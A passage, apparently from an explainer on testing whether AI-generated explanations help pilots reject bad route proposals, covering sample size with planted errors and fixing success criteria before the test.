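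The test also needs enough participants. Suppose each pilot judges one planted error, and explanations reduce the share who accept it from 50% to 25%. The operator would need about 58 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Planting several errors per pilot reduces that number, but not in proportion, because some people accept almost everything. Eight of RoboLeader's 60 participants accepted all six bad proposals.

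The operator should also decide before the test what result would justify using the explanations. For example, it might require that the explanations halve the share of bad routes that pilots accept and lead them to reject no more than two extra good routes per 100. An operator that waits until it has the results will be tempted to pick whichever measure improved, and satisfaction is often the easiest to raise.
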